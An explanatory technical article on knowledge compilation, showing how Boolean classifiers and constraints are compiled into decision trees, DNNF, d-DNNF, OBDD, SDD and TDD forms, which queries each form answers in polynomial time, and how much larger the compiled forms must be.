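# Compiling classifiers and constraints into decision trees and tractable circuits: fast consistency checks and what they cost in size

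## What does compiling a classifier mean, and what is a consistency check?

Knowledge compilation is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for answering logical questions quickly. A program translates a formula or a classifier, once and in advance, into an equivalent form with a special structure, then uses that form to answer questions about the original. The most basic question is whether at least one assignment of yes/no values makes the formula true. Answering it is called a consistency check, and computer scientists also call the problem satisfiability, or SAT. No known method is fast for every formula, but some compiled forms can be checked in a single pass. However, the compiled form can be exponentially larger than the original.

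The field began with logical knowledge bases. The running example in Marquis's survey *Compile!* (2015) is a car configurator. A formula describes which combinations of engine, colour and number of seats the maker can sell, the customer picks some options, and the program must check whether any feasible car has all of them. Researchers later applied the same tools to trained classifiers. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, explains that this is possible because a classifier learned from data often computes a plain function from inputs to decisions, even if it calculates with probabilities or weights, and a program can write that function down as a logical circuit.

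One of his examples is a small probabilistic model that takes the results of a blood test, a urine test and a scan, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and outputs "yes" if the probability reaches a threshold. Three yes/no tests have only eight possible combinations of results. The compiled version gives the same decision on all eight and does no probabilistic calculation. Compiling a classifier means finding another representation of the same function, so the two agree on every input. In distillation, engineers instead train a simple model to imitate a complicated one, and the two may disagree on some inputs. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) describes an algorithm that compiles a probabilistic classifier with several classes into one circuit per class.

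### Features, formulas and trees

A Boolean feature is a property that an input either has (1) or lacks (0). With n such features there are 2^n possible inputs, and a Boolean classifier is a function f that assigns each of them to the positive class (1) or the negative class (0). The standing example here comes from Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (2023). A bank uses three features of a loan applicant:

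- x1: the applicant has a low income
- x2: the applicant has repaid an earlier loan
- x3: the applicant has debts

The bank's classifier grants the loan exactly when

f = (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3)

is true, where ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". If three digits stand for the values of x1, x2 and x3 in that order, the classifier grants the loan on 000, 001, 101 and 111 and refuses it on the other four inputs. This is a strange lending policy. It favours people with low incomes provided that they are in debt, and it refuses Bob, whose input is 110: low income, earlier loan repaid, no debts. The strangeness is deliberate, since Coste-Marquis and Marquis go on to correct the classifier.

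The same function can take several written forms, and most of the subject turns on the differences between them. A literal is a variable or its negation. A term is an AND of literals and a clause is an OR of literals. The formula above is an OR of terms, which makes it a DNF (disjunctive normal form). An AND of clauses is a CNF (conjunctive normal form), and the loan classifier has one of those too:

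(¬x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x1 ∨ ¬x2)

A Boolean circuit is more general than either. It is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates over the variables, without loops. Several gates can use the output of the same part, so the circuit stores that part only once. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, allow negation only on the variables themselves and measure a circuit's size by its number of connections. The loan DNF has size six, because two connections enter the OR gate and two enter each of the AND gates. Any circuit can be put in this form by pushing every NOT down to the variables, which at most doubles its size.

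A decision tree tests one variable at each inner node and gives a class at each leaf. For the loan, the tree first tests x1. If the income is low, it tests x3 and grants the loan to applicants with debts. If the income is not low, it tests x2 and grants the loan to applicants who have not repaid an earlier loan. The tree has three tests and four leaves. Every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives this as one reason for counting trees among the most interpretable models.

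A numeric test such as "income above 30" becomes a Boolean feature that is 1 when the number exceeds 30 and 0 otherwise. This discards the exact income, but loses nothing the classifier uses as long as it compares income only with 30. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, works through a medical decision tree that compares age with 18 and 40, and body mass index with 25, 27 and 30. Age therefore falls into three intervals and body mass index into four, which gives twelve combinations, and any two patients with the same combination get the same class. But Darwiche also reports random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) whose thresholds cut a single variable into thousands of intervals, and he prefers not to turn such variables into Boolean ones.

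Boolean features can allow combinations that cannot occur. For example, "aged at least 18" and "aged at least 40" have four possible combinations of values, but nobody is at least 40 and under 18. A constraint is a Boolean formula that the inputs, the outputs or both together must satisfy. A domain theory is a constraint on the features alone, which rules out impossible inputs like this one. Other constraints also involve the class, usually written y. The rule "do not lend to anyone who has not repaid an earlier loan" is ¬x2 ⇒ ¬y, where ⇒ means "implies".

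### One input against all inputs

Running a classifier on one input is easy in any of these forms. In a tree, the program follows a path. In a circuit, it sets the variables and computes each gate once, from the bottom up, so the work is proportional to the circuit's size.

One way to find out whether *any* input has some property is to try them all. A clerk could do this by hand for the loan's eight inputs, but thirty features already allow about a billion inputs and a hundred features more than 10^30, so this soon becomes impractical. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. If the steps grow with the square, doubling the input size makes the run four times as long. Trying every input takes exponential time, because the number of inputs grows as 2^n for n features, and a single extra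 feature doubles the run.

Consistency is NP-complete, both for circuits and for CNFs. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time. For consistency, the evidence is an assignment that makes the formula true, which may be hard to find. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one in polynomial time. A polynomial algorithm for consistency would therefore solve all of them, including many scheduling and routing problems. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. It was still open in late November 2026, when Maier (2026) wrote in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe the answer is no but that nobody has proved it since 1971. Hardness results in this field therefore include the condition "unless P = NP".

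NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a satisfying assignment, handle many large formulas well, but they are not guaranteed to be fast on every formula. Marquis points out that a customer's choices in the configurator can leave only a few feasible products that are hard to find, so the search may become slow while the customer is waiting.

The difficulty of a consistency check depends on the form of the formula as well as the function it represents. A DNF is easy to check because it is consistent whenever some term does not contain both a variable and its negation. Making that term's literals true satisfies the whole formula. In the loan example, the term ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 is enough to show that f is consistent. Checking whether the classifier can ever refuse a loan is harder, because it requires a consistency check on ¬f. Negating a DNF swaps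 its ANDs and ORs and negates its literals, which yields a CNF, and no fast general method is known for checking the consistency of a CNF.

### Turning questions into consistency checks

Most questions a bank, an auditor or an applicant would have about a classifier f can be answered by checking whether some formula built from f is consistent. The table gives these formulas for the loan example. In it, f | x1 means f with x1 fixed to 1, and f | ¬x1 means f with x1 fixed to 0. Fixing variables and simplifying the result is called conditioning.

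| Question | Formula to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the classifier ever grant a loan? | f | Consistent, e.g. 000 |
| Can it ever refuse one? | ¬f | Consistent, e.g. 010 |
| Can it break the rule ¬x2 ⇒ ¬y? | f ∧ ¬x2 | Consistent: 000, 001, 101 |
| Does it ever differ from g = x1 ∧ x3? | (f ∧ ¬g) ∨ (¬f ∧ g) | Consistent: 000, 001 |
| Do low income and no debts guarantee refusal? | f ∧ x1 ∧ ¬x3 | Inconsistent, so yes |
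| Can a higher income cost someone the loan? | (f \| x1) ∧ ¬(f \| ¬x1) | Consistent: x2 = x3 = 1 |

The row about the rule follows a general recipe. Let R be any rule about the features and the class. The classifier can violate R exactly when (f ⇔ y) ∧ ¬R is consistent, where f ⇔ y ties the variable y to the classifier's output. For this rule, ¬R is ¬x2 ∧ y, and the formula reduces to f ∧ ¬x2. A satisfying assignment describes a specific applicant for whom the rule fails, which is more useful than a bare "yes". If the check finds no such assignment, the classifier satisfies the rule on every input, which testing on samples could not establish. If some inputs are impossible, adding the domain theory to the formula with another ∧ keeps the check from reporting an applicant who cannot exist.

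Comparing two classifiers works the same way. The formula in the table is true exactly where f and g disagree, so they are equivalent if and only if the formula is inconsistent. After retraining a model, a bank could use this check to see whether any applicant would get a different answer from the new version.

The question about low income and no debts concerns a partial input, meaning an input with some features left open. A term γ guarantees refusal if f ∧ γ is inconsistent, and it guarantees the loan if ¬f ∧ γ is inconsistent. Darwiche and Marquis simplify this test with a theorem: f ∧ γ is consistent if and only if f | γ is. Fixing x1 to 1 and x3 to 0 in the loan formula makes both of its terms false, so the formula is false whatever x2 is. Bob's low income and lack of debts are therefore enough for the refusal. The term x2 ∧ ¬x3 also makes f false, so having repaid a loan and having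 no debts is enough to be turned down at any income. Darwiche calls each of these partial inputs a "sufficient reason", because it fixes the decision and dropping any feature from it would leave the decision open. Here the sufficient reasons show the fault in the policy more clearly than the formula does.

Darwiche asks of loan classifiers in general whether the bank can guarantee that an approved applicant would still get the loan with a higher income and everything else unchanged. The last row in the table checks this by comparing two applicants who differ only in x1, and its formula simplifies to x2 ∧ x3. So among people who have repaid an earlier loan and have debts, the classifier grants the loan to those with low incomes and refuses the rest.

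These reductions need more than a fast check on f. For f ∧ ¬g, a program must negate g and conjoin the result with f, and the conjunction must be in a form that still allows the fast check. This is why Darwiche and Marquis distinguish queries, which return information about a compiled form, from transformations, which produce a new one. Conditioning takes polynomial time for every form they survey, but whether negation and conjunction do depends on the form.

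The form of a classifier greatly affects which questions about it can be answered in polynomial time. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) compared kinds of classifier on nine questions of explanation and verification. All nine can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees, but none is tractable for DNFs, random forests, boosted trees or binarised neural networks (networks restricted to two-valued weights and activations).

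### Paying once, asking often

Knowledge compilation tries to move a classifier or a constraint from the hard kind of form to the easy kind. The part that stays fixed, say the catalogue of feasible cars, goes through the compiler offline. The part that varies, such as each customer's choices, arrives later. Marquis states the condition for success as a comparison of total times. If F is the fixed part, C(F) its compiled form and V1, ..., Vp the questions, compiling pays when

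time to build C(F) + time to answer V1, ..., Vp on C(F) < time to answer V1, ..., Vp on F.

Three separate costs are involved, and discussions of "efficient" compilation easily run them together.

Compile time is the time needed to build C(F), and it cannot be small in general. If a program could turn every CNF in polynomial time into a form with a polynomial-time consistency check, converting a formula and then checking it would solve SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The hard work therefore has to be done during compilation, before the first question arrives. For the same reason, a single consistency check never justifies compiling, as Darwiche and Marquis note. They accept a form as a target for compilation only if it also allows a polynomial-time test of whether the formula implies a given clause, a question that users ask repeatedly with different clauses.

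A larger compiled form takes more memory and adds work for every program that later reads it. Compile time alone doesn't determine this size, because a small compiled form may exist but take very long to find. When Darwiche and Marquis compare forms by size, they consider only whether a small equivalent exists, not how quickly a program can compute it.

Compilation is meant to reduce the time it takes to answer each question. For circuits in which the inputs of every AND gate share no variables (a property called decomposability), a consistency check takes time linear in the size of the circuit. In claims like this, "linear" and "polynomial" refer to the size of the compiled form, not the size of the formula or classifier that was compiled.

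The crudest compiled form of a Boolean classifier is a table that lists every input with its class. A consistency check scans the table for a row with class 1, which takes time linear in the table's size. The table has eight rows for the loan example, but about 1.1 trillion for a classifier with forty features. Better forms avoid this growth for many functions, but not for all. For each method that Marquis reviews for testing whether a formula implies a clause, there are families of formulas whose compiled size grows exponentially with the size of the original. Answering a query on such a compiled form can take longer than answering it on the original formula, even though the query algorithm runs in time polynomial in the compiled form's size.

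## Which trees and circuits allow a fast consistency check?

The easiest form to check is a decision tree in which no path tests a variable twice. Every leaf of such a tree can be reached by setting the variables on its path to the values the path requires and the other variables to any values. So the tree is consistent exactly when it has a leaf of class 1.

A program can also use the leaves to count the satisfying assignments, which logicians call models. With n variables in total, a path of d tests leaves n − d variables free, so 2^(n − d) inputs end at its leaf. Since no input ends at two leaves, the number of models is the sum of 2^(n − d) over all leaves of class 1. The loan tree has three variables and two such leaves, each after two tests, so 2 + 2 = 4 inputs lead to a loan. In a tree over thirty features, a 1-leaf directly below the root accounts for 2^29 inputs, about 537 million,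 which the program counts without enumerating them.

Other questions are nearly as easy. The bank refuses at least one possible applicant if the tree has a 0-leaf. To check whether two trees compute the same function, a program compares each path of one with each path of the other. The functions differ if two paths have compatible tests but end in different classes. For example, a tree for g = x1 ∧ x3 refuses everyone with x1 = 0, while the loan tree for f grants the loan when x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. These two paths are compatible, so f and g differ on 000. The number of pairs is the product of the trees' leaf counts, which is polynomial in the size of the trees.

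If a path tests a variable x1 twice, its 1-leaf may require x1 to be both 0 and 1, so no input reaches it. In a tree, a program can easily fix this by walking down from the root, tracking the values fixed so far, and cutting off every branch that contradicts them.

The repair works only if each node can be reached by just one path. Many trees repeat the same subtree, and a binary decision diagram (BDD) saves space by storing it once and letting several branches lead to it. A branch below a shared node may then be impossible for inputs that arrive by one path but possible for those that arrive by another, so the program can no longer cut it off. Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time consistency check exists for unrestricted BDDs unless P = NP. If no path tests a variable twice, the diagram is a free BDD (FBDD), and the simple check works again because every path from the root to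 the 1-leaf matches at least one input.

### Why shared variables block the check

The natural way to check a circuit for consistency is to work from the variables up to the output, marking each gate as consistent or inconsistent. This is easy for OR gates, which are consistent if at least one input is, but harder for AND gates.

In the loan example, the formula f ∧ x1 ∧ ¬x3 is consistent if someone with a low income and no debts can get the loan. All three inputs of its AND gate are consistent, since 000 satisfies the classifier f and each of the literals x1 and ¬x3 can be satisfied. But the bank refuses every applicant with a low income and no debts, so no single assignment satisfies all three inputs. A program that marked the gate consistent because all its inputs are would therefore be wrong. A yes/no mark doesn't record which assignments satisfy an input. The program could instead keep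 a complete list of satisfying assignments at every gate, but the lists can be exponentially long.

In a decomposable circuit, the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so any assignment that satisfies one input can be combined with any assignment that satisfies another. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) describes such a gate as a Cartesian product, whose models are all the combinations of a model of one input with a model of the other. A consistency check therefore needs only one mark per gate, recording whether the gate is satisfiable.

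A decomposable circuit with negation only on variables is a DNNF, short for decomposable negation normal form. Every DNF becomes one as soon as a program deletes the terms that contain both a variable and its negation. Decomposability is also easy to verify, by collecting the variables below each gate and looking for overlaps. The consistency check on a DNNF goes as follows:

1. Mark every literal and the constant 1 as consistent, and the constant 0 as inconsistent.
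2. Mark an OR gate as consistent if at least one of its inputs is consistent.
3. Mark an AND gate as consistent if all of its inputs are consistent.
4. The mark on the output gate is the answer.

The program looks at each connection once, so the time is linear in the size of the circuit.

Darwiche and Marquis draw a small circuit that is useful for trying this out. It has four variables and is true when an odd number of them are 1:

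- P1 = (¬A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B), true when exactly one of A and B is 1
- P0 = (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B), true when both or neither are 1
- Q1 and Q0, the same two formulas for C and D
- output = (P1 ∧ Q0) ∨ (P0 ∧ Q1)

The circuit has 30 connections, and all its AND gates are decomposable. With no variables fixed, every gate is marked "consistent". If A and B are both fixed to 1, each AND gate in P1 has a 0 among its inputs, so P1 is inconsistent. P0 is still consistent because of A ∧ B, and Q0 and Q1 also remain consistent. At the top, P1 ∧ Q0 is inconsistent but P0 ∧ Q1 is consistent, so the output is consistent.

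To find a satisfying assignment, the program walks back down from the output, picking one consistent input at each OR gate and following all inputs at each AND gate. Here it goes through P0 ∧ Q1, and inside Q1 it can pick ¬C ∧ D, which gives the assignment 1101. The walk never collects both a variable and its negation, because the inputs of an AND gate share no variables.

If C and D are fixed to 1 as well, Q1 becomes inconsistent, and so do both upper AND gates and the output. The circuit therefore implies the clause ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D. In general, a formula implies a clause exactly when making every literal of the clause false leaves the formula inconsistent. Conditioning a DNNF takes linear time, so testing whether it implies a clause does too. The car configurator can likewise fix the customer's choices in the compiled circuit and run the check again.

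A program can also list all the models. It fixes the variables one by one and checks consistency before each step, so it never enters a branch without models. Each model requires at most two checks per variable, although the number of models may be exponential.

Darwiche and Marquis examined several other restrictions on circuits, including determinism and a limit of two levels of gates, but none of these gives a polynomial-time consistency check by itself. Decomposability does, but it doesn't give a polynomial-time test of validity, that is, of whether every assignment makes a formula true. No such test exists for DNNFs unless P = NP, because DNFs are DNNFs and testing a DNF for validity amounts to checking a CNF for consistency. A bank with a classifier in DNNF can therefore always find out quickly whether anyone gets a loan, but it can't always find out quickly whether anyone is refused.

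### Counting models

Counting also fails on a general DNNF, because several inputs of an OR gate can be true at once. The loan classifier stays the same function if it gets a third term, ¬x2 ∧ x3:

f = (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3) ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3)

Each term has two models among the eight inputs, and adding them up gives six. The correct number is four, because the sum counts 001 under both the first and third terms and 101 under both the second and third.

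This cannot happen in a deterministic circuit, because no assignment makes two inputs of the same OR gate true. A circuit that is both deterministic and decomposable is a d-DNNF. The original loan formula is one, because one of its two terms contains x1 and the other contains its negation. To count the models of a d-DNNF, a program starts with 1 for each literal and works upwards, multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates.

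Before adding the counts of an OR gate's branches, the program must double each branch's count for every variable that appears under the gate but not in that branch. In (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3), each AND gate gets the count 1 × 1 = 1. The left branch lacks x3 and the right branch lacks x2. Since the missing variable can take either value, each count doubles, and the total is 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 1 + 1 = 2. The final count also doubles for each of the classifier's features that doesn't appear anywhere in the circuit.

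Darwiche and Marquis handle missing variables by changing the circuit instead. They attach x ∨ ¬x with an AND gate to every branch that lacks x, which adds only polynomially many connections. The resulting *smooth* circuit needs no correction. The parity circuit above is already smooth. Each lower AND gate has one model, each of P1, P0, Q1 and Q0 has two, each upper AND gate has 2 × 2 = 4, and the output has 4 + 4 = 8, the expected half of the sixteen inputs.

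A decision tree is a special case of a d-DNNF. A test on x, with α below the 1-branch and β below the 0-branch, is the gate (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β). The factor 2^(n − d) for a leaf is the same correction for missing variables.

A program that can count models quickly can also check validity quickly, because a formula over n variables is valid exactly when it has 2^n models. The loan classifier has four models rather than eight, so it rejects some inputs. Counting also shows whether a partial input guarantees the loan. With x1 and x3 fixed to 1, both remaining inputs are models, so a low income together with debts is enough for approval.

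Counts treat all inputs alike, but real applicants are not spread evenly over them. Darwiche describes a weighted version in which each literal has a weight, the weight of an input is the product of the weights of its literals, and the program adds up the weights of the models. Suppose that 30% of applicants have a low income, 60% have repaid a loan and 50% have debts, and that these features are independent. The loan circuit then gives

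0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.43,

so the bank approves 43% of applicants. Missing variables need no correction here because the two weights of each variable add up to 1. Independence is a doubtful assumption for income and debt. Darwiche explains that researchers can encode a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model in which variables depend on each other, as a formula with weights, and this extends the method to dependent features.

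Determinism, unlike decomposability, is hard to verify, because whether two gates can be true together depends on the functions they compute, not just on their variables. According to *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026), deciding whether a given OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that a formula has no models. A user who receives a DNNF from someone else may therefore be unable to confirm that model counts computed from it are right.

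One way around this is to allow only OR gates that are deterministic by construction. In a Decision-DNNF, every OR gate tests a variable x, using one subcircuit if x is 1 and another if x is 0. Neither subcircuit may contain x. One branch requires x to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0, so they cannot both be true. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) notes that a program can turn a Decision-DNNF into an ordinary d-DNNF in linear time. A Decision-DNNF is more general than an FBDD because it can also have AND gates that split the problem into independent parts.

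### Fixed orders and canonical forms

Suppose a bank has compiled last year's classifier and this year's into circuits and wants to know whether they compute the same function. Two d-DNNFs can look completely different even when they do. The forms that make this comparison easy restrict the order in which a circuit can process its variables.

The best known of them is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a BDD that tests the variables in the same order on every path, although a path may skip some. Merging the loan tree's two 1-leaves and its two 0-leaves turns it into an OBDD for the order x1, x2, x3. For the parity of A, B, C and D, an OBDD has one node for A and two for each later variable, one for an odd number of 1s so far and one for an even number. That makes seven test nodes, whereas a decision tree needs fifteen.

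An OBDD can still contain unnecessary nodes. *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026) defines an OBDD as *reduced* if no node has two branches leading to the same place and no two nodes compute the same function. For a given order, every function has exactly one reduced OBDD, which is also the smallest, so this form is called canonical. To compare two classifiers, a program reduces both diagrams in polynomial time and checks whether they are identical. Checking consistency is trivial because a reduced OBDD is inconsistent only if it consists of a single 0-leaf. *FeynmanDD* (2025), which uses decision diagrams to analyse quantum circuits, notes that counting takes time linear in the size of the diagram. Negation only requires swapping the 0-leaf and the 1-leaf.

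Ordering the variables in a single line is a severe restriction. *New Compilation Languages Based on Structured Decomposability* (Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche, 2008) replaced the line with a vtree, a binary tree with one leaf for each variable. A circuit with two-input AND gates follows the vtree if, for each AND gate, there is a vtree node such that one input uses only variables from the node's left side and the other uses only variables from its right side. A DNNF that follows some vtree is a structured DNNF, and if it is also deterministic, it is a structured d-DNNF.

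The parity circuit follows a vtree with A and B on one side of the root and C and D on the other. By contrast, Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche give a small circuit that follows no vtree:

((a ∧ b) ∧ (c ∧ ¬d)) ∨ ((a ∧ c) ∧ (b ∧ d))

The circuit is a valid d-DNNF, but no single vtree fits it. Its left branch separates a and b from c and d, while its right branch separates a and c from b and d, and the lowest vtree node above all four variables can split them in only one of these ways. Vtrees generalise variable orders, since an order corresponds to a vtree in which every inner node has a single variable on one side.

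Structure and determinism together allow a polynomial-time equivalence test, though structure alone makes no further query polynomial. A program can conjoin two structured d-DNNFs that follow the same vtree in time proportional to the product of their sizes, and the result is again a structured d-DNNF. Two formulas f and g are equivalent exactly when f, g and f ∧ g all have the same number of models. In the loan example, f has four models, while g = x1 ∧ x3 and f ∧ g have two each, so the classifiers differ. Because g and f ∧ g have the same number of models, g implies f, which means that anyone approved under g would also be approved under f.

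The conjoining algorithm also helps verify determinism. To test whether two inputs of an OR gate can be true together, a program conjoins them and runs the consistency check on the result. This takes polynomial time in a structured circuit, so a user can check that the circuit is deterministic without trusting whoever compiled it.

### Sentential and tree decision diagrams

Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) restrict structured d-DNNFs further. Let X be the variables on the left side of a vtree node and Y those on the right. An SDD represents a function of these variables as

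(p1 ∧ s1) ∨ ... ∨ (pk ∧ sk),

where each p, called a prime, uses only variables in X, and each s, called a sub, uses only variables in Y. Every assignment to X must make exactly one prime true. The primes and subs are themselves SDDs for the smaller parts of the vtree. An OBDD node is the special case with two primes, x and ¬x. An SDD can branch on whole formulas instead. The parity circuit is an SDD with the primes P1 and P0, since exactly one of them is true whatever the values of A and B, and with the subs Q0 and Q1.

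SDDs are easy to negate because exactly one prime is true, so a program can keep the primes and negate the subs. In the parity circuit, this swaps Q0 and Q1, and the result is true for an even number of 1s. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) showed that structured d-DNNFs cannot be negated in polynomial time, a question that was still open in 2008. Using negation and conjunction, a program can test whether an SDD f implies another SDD g by checking that f ∧ ¬g is inconsistent. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) confirms that this test takes polynomial time for SDDs that follow the same vtree.

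SDDs also have a canonical form, but it is less useful than that of OBDDs. Capelli and colleagues explain that the canonical SDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the same function. The conjunction of two canonical SDDs can also grow exponentially when it is put back into canonical form.

Capelli and colleagues therefore introduced tree decision diagrams (TDDs), which follow a vtree but keep the good properties of OBDDs. A TDD has a set of nodes for each node of the vtree. At an inner vtree node, each TDD node is a list of pairs, and each pair joins one node from the left side with one from the right. The TDD node is true if both members of some pair are true. No pair may appear in the lists of two nodes. Together with a similar rule for the leaves, this guarantees that at most one node in each set is true under any assignment. A program can verify the rule by comparing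 the lists, without reasoning about the functions the nodes represent.

A program shrinks a TDD by repeatedly merging pairs of nodes that the rest of the diagram uses in exactly the same way. When no such pairs remain, the diagram is the unique smallest TDD for that function and vtree. The parity function needs just two nodes for the part of the vtree with A and B, because these variables affect the result only through whether their sum is odd or even.

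### Other routes to a fast check

Consistency is also easy to check for a CNF that lists all its prime implicates, even if its clauses share variables and it is therefore not decomposable. A clause is a prime implicate of a formula if the formula implies it but would not imply it if any literal were removed. The loan classifier has three: ¬x1 ∨ x3, x1 ∨ ¬x2 and ¬x2 ∨ x3. The CNF in the previous section contained the first two, and the third follows from them. A CNF that lists all its prime implicates implies a given clause (other than one that is always true) exactly when some clause on the list is part of it. The formula is inconsistent only if the list contains the empty clause. Two formulas with the same list are equivalent. These checks are fast relative to the size of the list, but counting models remains hard.

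Linear equations also allow a fast consistency check, even when they share all their variables. For example, the constraints "exactly one of a and b", "exactly one of b and c" and "exactly one of a and c" can be written as a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + c = 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding them gives 0 = 1, so they are inconsistent. The ordinary method of eliminating variables finds such contradictions in polynomial time. Extended affine decision trees build on equations of this kind and allow fast counting. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) notes that most well-known forms with fast counting are special cases of d-DNNF. Extended affine decision trees are an exception because, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, some of them have no equivalent d-DNNF of polynomial size.

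### Which questions each form can answer

The table combines the results of Darwiche and Marquis and of Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche with the newer ones. "Yes" means an algorithm answers the question in time polynomial in the size of the form. "No" means no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Form | Consistency | Validity | Implies a clause | Counting | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit without restrictions | no | no | no | no | no |
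| CNF | no | yes | no | no | no |
| CNF listing all prime implicates | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DNF | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| DNNF, structured or not | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | yes | open |
| Decision-DNNF, FBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | open |
| Structured d-DNNF, SDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes for the same vtree, otherwise open |
| TDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, even for different vtrees |
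| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, even for different orders |
| Decision tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The open entries all concern equivalence. *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (Berkholz and Micun, September 2026) still described it as unresolved whether the equivalence of SDDs or structured d-DNNFs over different vtrees can be tested in polynomial time. No polynomial test was therefore known for general d-DNNFs either, since such a test would also work on structured ones. In 2002, Darwiche and Marquis thought a polynomial algorithm for FBDDs was unlikely to be found soon, after intensive study by others, and none seems to have appeared since.

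Berkholz and Micun showed that equivalence of two TDDs can be checked in polynomial time even when their vtrees differ. Their algorithm converts a TDD to another vtree and produces the smallest TDD for it, in time polynomial in the sizes of the old and new diagrams. The new diagram may be huge, but if two TDDs are equivalent, converting one to the vtree of the other gives a diagram no larger than the other. The program can therefore set a time limit based on the two known sizes, and if the conversion exceeds it, the functions are different. This argument doesn't work for implication, because the two functions may differ and the size of one diagram then gives no bound on the size of the converted one. Darwiche and Marquis found the same split for OBDDs with different orders, where equivalence can be checked in polynomial time but implication cannot unless P = NP.

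In practice, the open entries matter less than they might seem to, because a randomised test exists for both FBDDs and d-DNNFs. It reuses the weighted count. The program picks a random whole number r for each variable x, gives x the weight r and ¬x the weight 1 − r, and computes the total for both circuits. These weights aren't probabilities, but the multiplications and additions are the same. Take r = 2, 5 and 3 for x1, x2 and x3. The loan circuit gives

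(1 − 2) × (1 − 5) + 2 × 3 = 10.

A second d-DNNF for the same classifier starts with x2 instead: (¬x2 ∧ (¬x1 ∨ (x1 ∧ x3))) ∨ (x2 ∧ x1 ∧ x3). Its total is also 10, since (−4) × (−1 + 6) + 5 × 6 = 10. A different classifier, g = x1 ∧ x3, has a total of 6.

Equivalent circuits always give the same total, because the total depends only on the models. Circuits for different functions can also give the same total by chance, but if the program draws each number from a range of S values, the probability of this is at most n/S. For thirty features and a range of a billion values, that is 3 in 100 million, and every repetition with new numbers reduces it further. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time test can be always correct without using randomness. A proof that testing d-DNNFs for equivalence is as hard as SAT would be very surprising, since randomised algorithms could then solve every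 problem in NP in polynomial time.

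## How much larger must a form be to allow fast checks?

Fast checks help only if the compiled form is reasonably small. Darwiche and Marquis compare forms by their *succinctness*. Form A is at least as succinct as form B if there is a polynomial p such that every B-circuit of size s has an equivalent A-circuit of size at most p(s). A is strictly more succinct than B if, in addition, B is not at least as succinct as A. The two forms are incomparable if neither is at least as succinct as the other.

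To show that B cannot match A, a researcher needs a family of functions, one for each number of variables n. The functions must have small A-circuits, but their smallest B-circuits must grow faster than any polynomial in n. How much faster they grow makes a large difference. For n = 1,024, the polynomial n² is about a million, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, and the exponential 2^n is about 10^308.

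Most Boolean functions are large in every form. A table for a function of 21 features takes 2^21 bits, about two million, and there are 2^(2^21) such functions, too many for each to have its own short bit string. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table. Succinctness therefore concerns the rare functions that are small in at least one form, including any that a person has written as a short list of rules.

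A general form is at least as succinct as its special cases. Decision trees and OBDDs are both kinds of FBDD. An FBDD is a d-DNNF in another notation, a d-DNNF is a DNNF, and a DNNF is a circuit. OBDDs are also linked to d-DNNFs through a sequence of forms that follow a vtree: TDDs, SDDs and structured d-DNNFs. Nearly every step to a more general form can reduce size by more than a polynomial factor.

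### Majority and parity

The majority function of 21 features is 1 when at least 11 of them are 1. A random forest can compute it with 21 trees that each test one feature and vote, but a single decision tree for it must be enormous.

An input with exactly 11 ones belongs to class 1, so it reaches a leaf with class 1. The path to that leaf must test all 11 features that equal 1. If it skipped one, the input with that feature changed to 0 would reach the same leaf, even though it has only ten ones and belongs to class 0. Any input with exactly 11 ones that reaches this leaf must therefore have its ones in the same 11 places, which makes it the same input. So each input with exactly 11 ones needs its own 1-leaf, and there are C(21, 11) = 352,716 such inputs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

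By the same argument, each input with exactly 11 zeros needs its own 0-leaf, so the tree needs at least 705,432 leaves in total. This bound is exact, because a tree that reads the features in order and stops at the eleventh 1 or the eleventh 0 has that many leaves.

An OBDD can merge all paths that have seen the same number of ones and the same number of zeros. While the result is still open, each of these numbers is between 0 and 10, so 11 × 11 = 121 test nodes are enough. In general the OBDD grows as n² and the tree exponentially:

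| Features | Fewest leaves in a tree | Test nodes in an OBDD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 924 | 36 |
| 21 | 705,432 | 121 |
| 41 | 538,257,874,440 | 441 |

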